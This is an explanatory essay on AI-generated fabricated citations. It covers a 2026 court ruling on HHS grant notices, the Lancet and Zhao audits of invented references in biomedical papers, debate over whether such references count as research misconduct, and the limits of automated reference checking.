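Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in his 19 August *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that the studies cited on body literacy seemed either not to exist or not to support the claims attached to them, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to a declaration he cited from the plaintiffs, five of the seven articles could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of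 articles in different journals.

The court did not establish that anyone at HHS had used AI. The three misplaced titles are weaker evidence of AI use than the two apparent inventions, because people also attribute articles to the wrong journals. The judge was working from an early record that HHS had barely contested, and he warned that his conclusions could change. Press coverage was less careful, and *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) ran under a headline that the judge "Finds HHS Used Fake Sources".

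The references take up one sentence of the 61-page opinion. The judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues, mainly because he thought the new policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious". US law forbids agencies to act in this way, and he gave several reasons:

- **Vague terms.** HHS banned content that "normalizes" teenage sexual activity without defining the word, so grant holders could not tell whether they were allowed to discuss sex at all.
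- **Missing or contrary evidence.** HHS required abstinence education everywhere without addressing evidence that abstinence-only teaching is ineffective. It also acknowledged that the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy.
- **The intent of Congress.** Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence education, which suggests that it didn't want the main programme limited to that approach.
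- **An unexplained change.** HHS cut the funding period from five years to two and apparently dropped its expert review of which programmes work, without explaining why.

The judge would probably have issued the injunction even if all seven references had been sound. It stops HHS from applying the new policy through the notices but does not restore the cancelled grants, because the judge was unsure he had the power to do so.

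Under the legal standard in the ruling, an agency's action must be "reasonable and reasonably explained". The plaintiffs had to show that HHS had probably given no adequate reason for requiring body literacy lessons. They did not have to prove that the lessons fail to prevent pregnancy, which may be unknown. An unsupported claim can therefore count against an agency even if it later turns out to be true.

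Courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, and Judge Cooper refused to consider softer versions of the policy that government lawyers offered at the hearing. By the same logic, HHS could not save the notices by having its lawyers cite real studies in court, although it could issue new notices with a better explanation. The White House was under no such restriction when it replaced the MAHA report's references overnight.

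Agencies can still act on uncertain evidence. They may change a policy without proving that the new one is better, as long as they acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. HHS could have described body literacy as a promising but untested idea and explained why it deserved a trial. But the duty to give reasons applies only to final actions with legal consequences, so it probably doesn't cover a report that just describes a problem or gives advice.

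### The audit of biomedical papers

Policy documents with sound reference lists may still rest on papers that cite invented work. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of such citations. *The Lancet* published the audit in May 2026 as *Fabricated citations*, a research letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues.

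The team examined 2.47 million papers that entered the open-access part of PubMed Central, a public archive, between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Their software compared each reference's title with the database record for its identifier. If they did not match, it searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as invented if its title was missing from all four, and as an ordinary error if the title was found under another identifier. The software checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers (CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026)).

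| Period | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have reached print. That timing fits AI as a cause but doesn't prove it. Topaz and colleagues also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two authors had written 11 papers that contained 15 invented references in total.

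Review articles had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 papers, 57% higher than the 10.6 for other types. Reviews usually cite more works, so each reference in a review may be just as reliable as one in another type of paper. The higher rate still matters because guideline panels rely on reviews. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, said in a press release that some of the invented references had already appeared in systematic reviews, which are meant to collect all the evidence on a question.

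The count of fabricated references is probably too low. About 9% of the flagged references were false alarms, but according to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers, and the team did not estimate how many fabrications the software missed.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the scale of the problem differently, using 111 million references from PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review). They measured the share of references that matched no known title before chatbots became common, treated it as the normal error rate, and attributed the increase since then to AI. For PubMed Central, the increase had reached 0.27% of references by August 2025, or about 8,140 references that month, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years.

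The two audits' rates per reference differ about twentyfold. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, or 0.013% of references, given about 39 checked per paper. Zhao's method includes references without identifiers, but it also attributes to AI any growth in unmatched titles since 2022 that has other causes. Both audits found a steep rise from 2024, so the trend is much more certain than the rate.

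Automated audits can also go badly wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models led nowhere, but the researchers later rechecked and corrected their work. Software that reads references from PDF files can lose a space and break a genuine identifier, or mistake a piece of a table for a reference. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which is known for its systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* letter gave too little detail about its methods, although the team had validated its approach on 500 records.

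Peer review seems to remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the suspected invented references were still there.

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz's team audited them, though many may not have known about the problem. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with doubtful references back to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion. PLOS was exploring automatic screening across its journals. Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature, IEEE and Sage did not respond in the short time before publication. Topaz's team recommends that publishers check references before peer review, screen published papers, and issue corrections or retractions where an invented reference undermines the conclusions.

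### Whether invented references are misconduct

US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. To prove misconduct, an institution must show that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that an invented reference can meet the definition of research misconduct when references serve as data. References in most papers give credit or background, but in a review article they are the evidence. If a review reports that five of 100 articles mention a certain side effect of a drug, and a model invented all five, the author has reported made-up data. Resnik and Hosseini consider this reckless if the author never checked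 the model's output, because models are well known to invent references.

They acknowledge that the federal definition was probably written without such cases in mind, but argue that rules have to be applied to new technology. They respond to the worry that universities would be overwhelmed by allegations by pointing out that their proposal covers only references that serve as data, and that they do not ask universities to search old papers for offenders.

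Proving misconduct may be the harder problem. The published paper doesn't show whether its author was careless, which is not misconduct, or indifferent to a known risk, which could be. Resnik and Hosseini note that institutions have rarely found misconduct based on recklessness alone. PLOS does not treat every invented reference as misconduct, because the definition involves intent and the researcher's institution decides whether misconduct occurred.

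Journals can retract a paper without deciding whether anyone committed misconduct. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with an invented reference, since authors are responsible for everything they sign. Resnik and Topaz would base the decision on the reference's role in the paper. Of the affected papers in the audit, 91% had only one or two invented references, and Topaz thinks a correction is often enough when those references are incidental. But in one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented.

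Bauchner and Rivara's rule is easier to apply and might make authors more careful. But someone writing a guideline mainly needs to know whether the paper's conclusion holds without the reference, and that requires judging the reference's role in the paper. Retracting a sound trial over one invented reference in its introduction would remove good evidence.

These rules apply to research, so they don't clearly cover a grant notice or a consultant's plan. Consultants are held accountable through their contracts. Shepherd, a public policy scholar at Carleton University, told Medicine Hat News (2025) that a Canadian government employee who submitted work based on false evidence would face at least a reprimand.

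### What a lookup cannot find

Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, separate three questions about a reference: whether the work exists, whether its details are correct, and whether it supports the claim. Software can usually answer the first two from databases, though a failed search should lead to a manual check. The third requires someone to read the source and compare its population, outcome and strength of evidence with the claim. Looking up Figueiro's study would have shown that the citation named the wrong journal, but only reading it would have shown that the participants were not children.

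Citing sources that don't support a claim is a much older problem than citing invented ones, and probably a larger one. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis which found that almost 17% of the statements medical papers attributed to a source were inaccurate. In about half of those cases, or roughly 8% of all attributed statements, the source did not support the statement at all. That rate is about 30 times the higher estimate for invented references in PubMed Central. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

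Automatic screening for invented references could hide unsupported claims. If a journal's software rejects a reference, a hurried author can ask a model for a real one on the same topic. The new reference will pass the screening whether or not it supports the claim, and readers will no longer have a nonexistent source to alert them.

When a forecast has no stated basis, the software has no reference to look up and so can't find a false one. Suppose a workforce plan predicts, without a source or a calculation, that a region will be short of 180 nurses in five years. Like any forecast, this can't be checked against the outcome yet. Even in five years, it may be impossible to tell whether the prediction was right, because the region may have hired more nurses in response.

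Readers can partly check the forecast if the plan shows its calculation. Suppose the region has 2,000 nurses and needs to keep that many, but loses 6% of its nurses each year and trains 80 new ones. Each year's total is 0.94 times the previous year's, plus 80. After five years the region has about 1,823 nurses, a shortage of 177. If it loses only 4% a year, the 80 new nurses exactly replace those who leave, and there is no shortage. The forecast therefore depends on the 6% figure, which readers can compare with the region's employment records.
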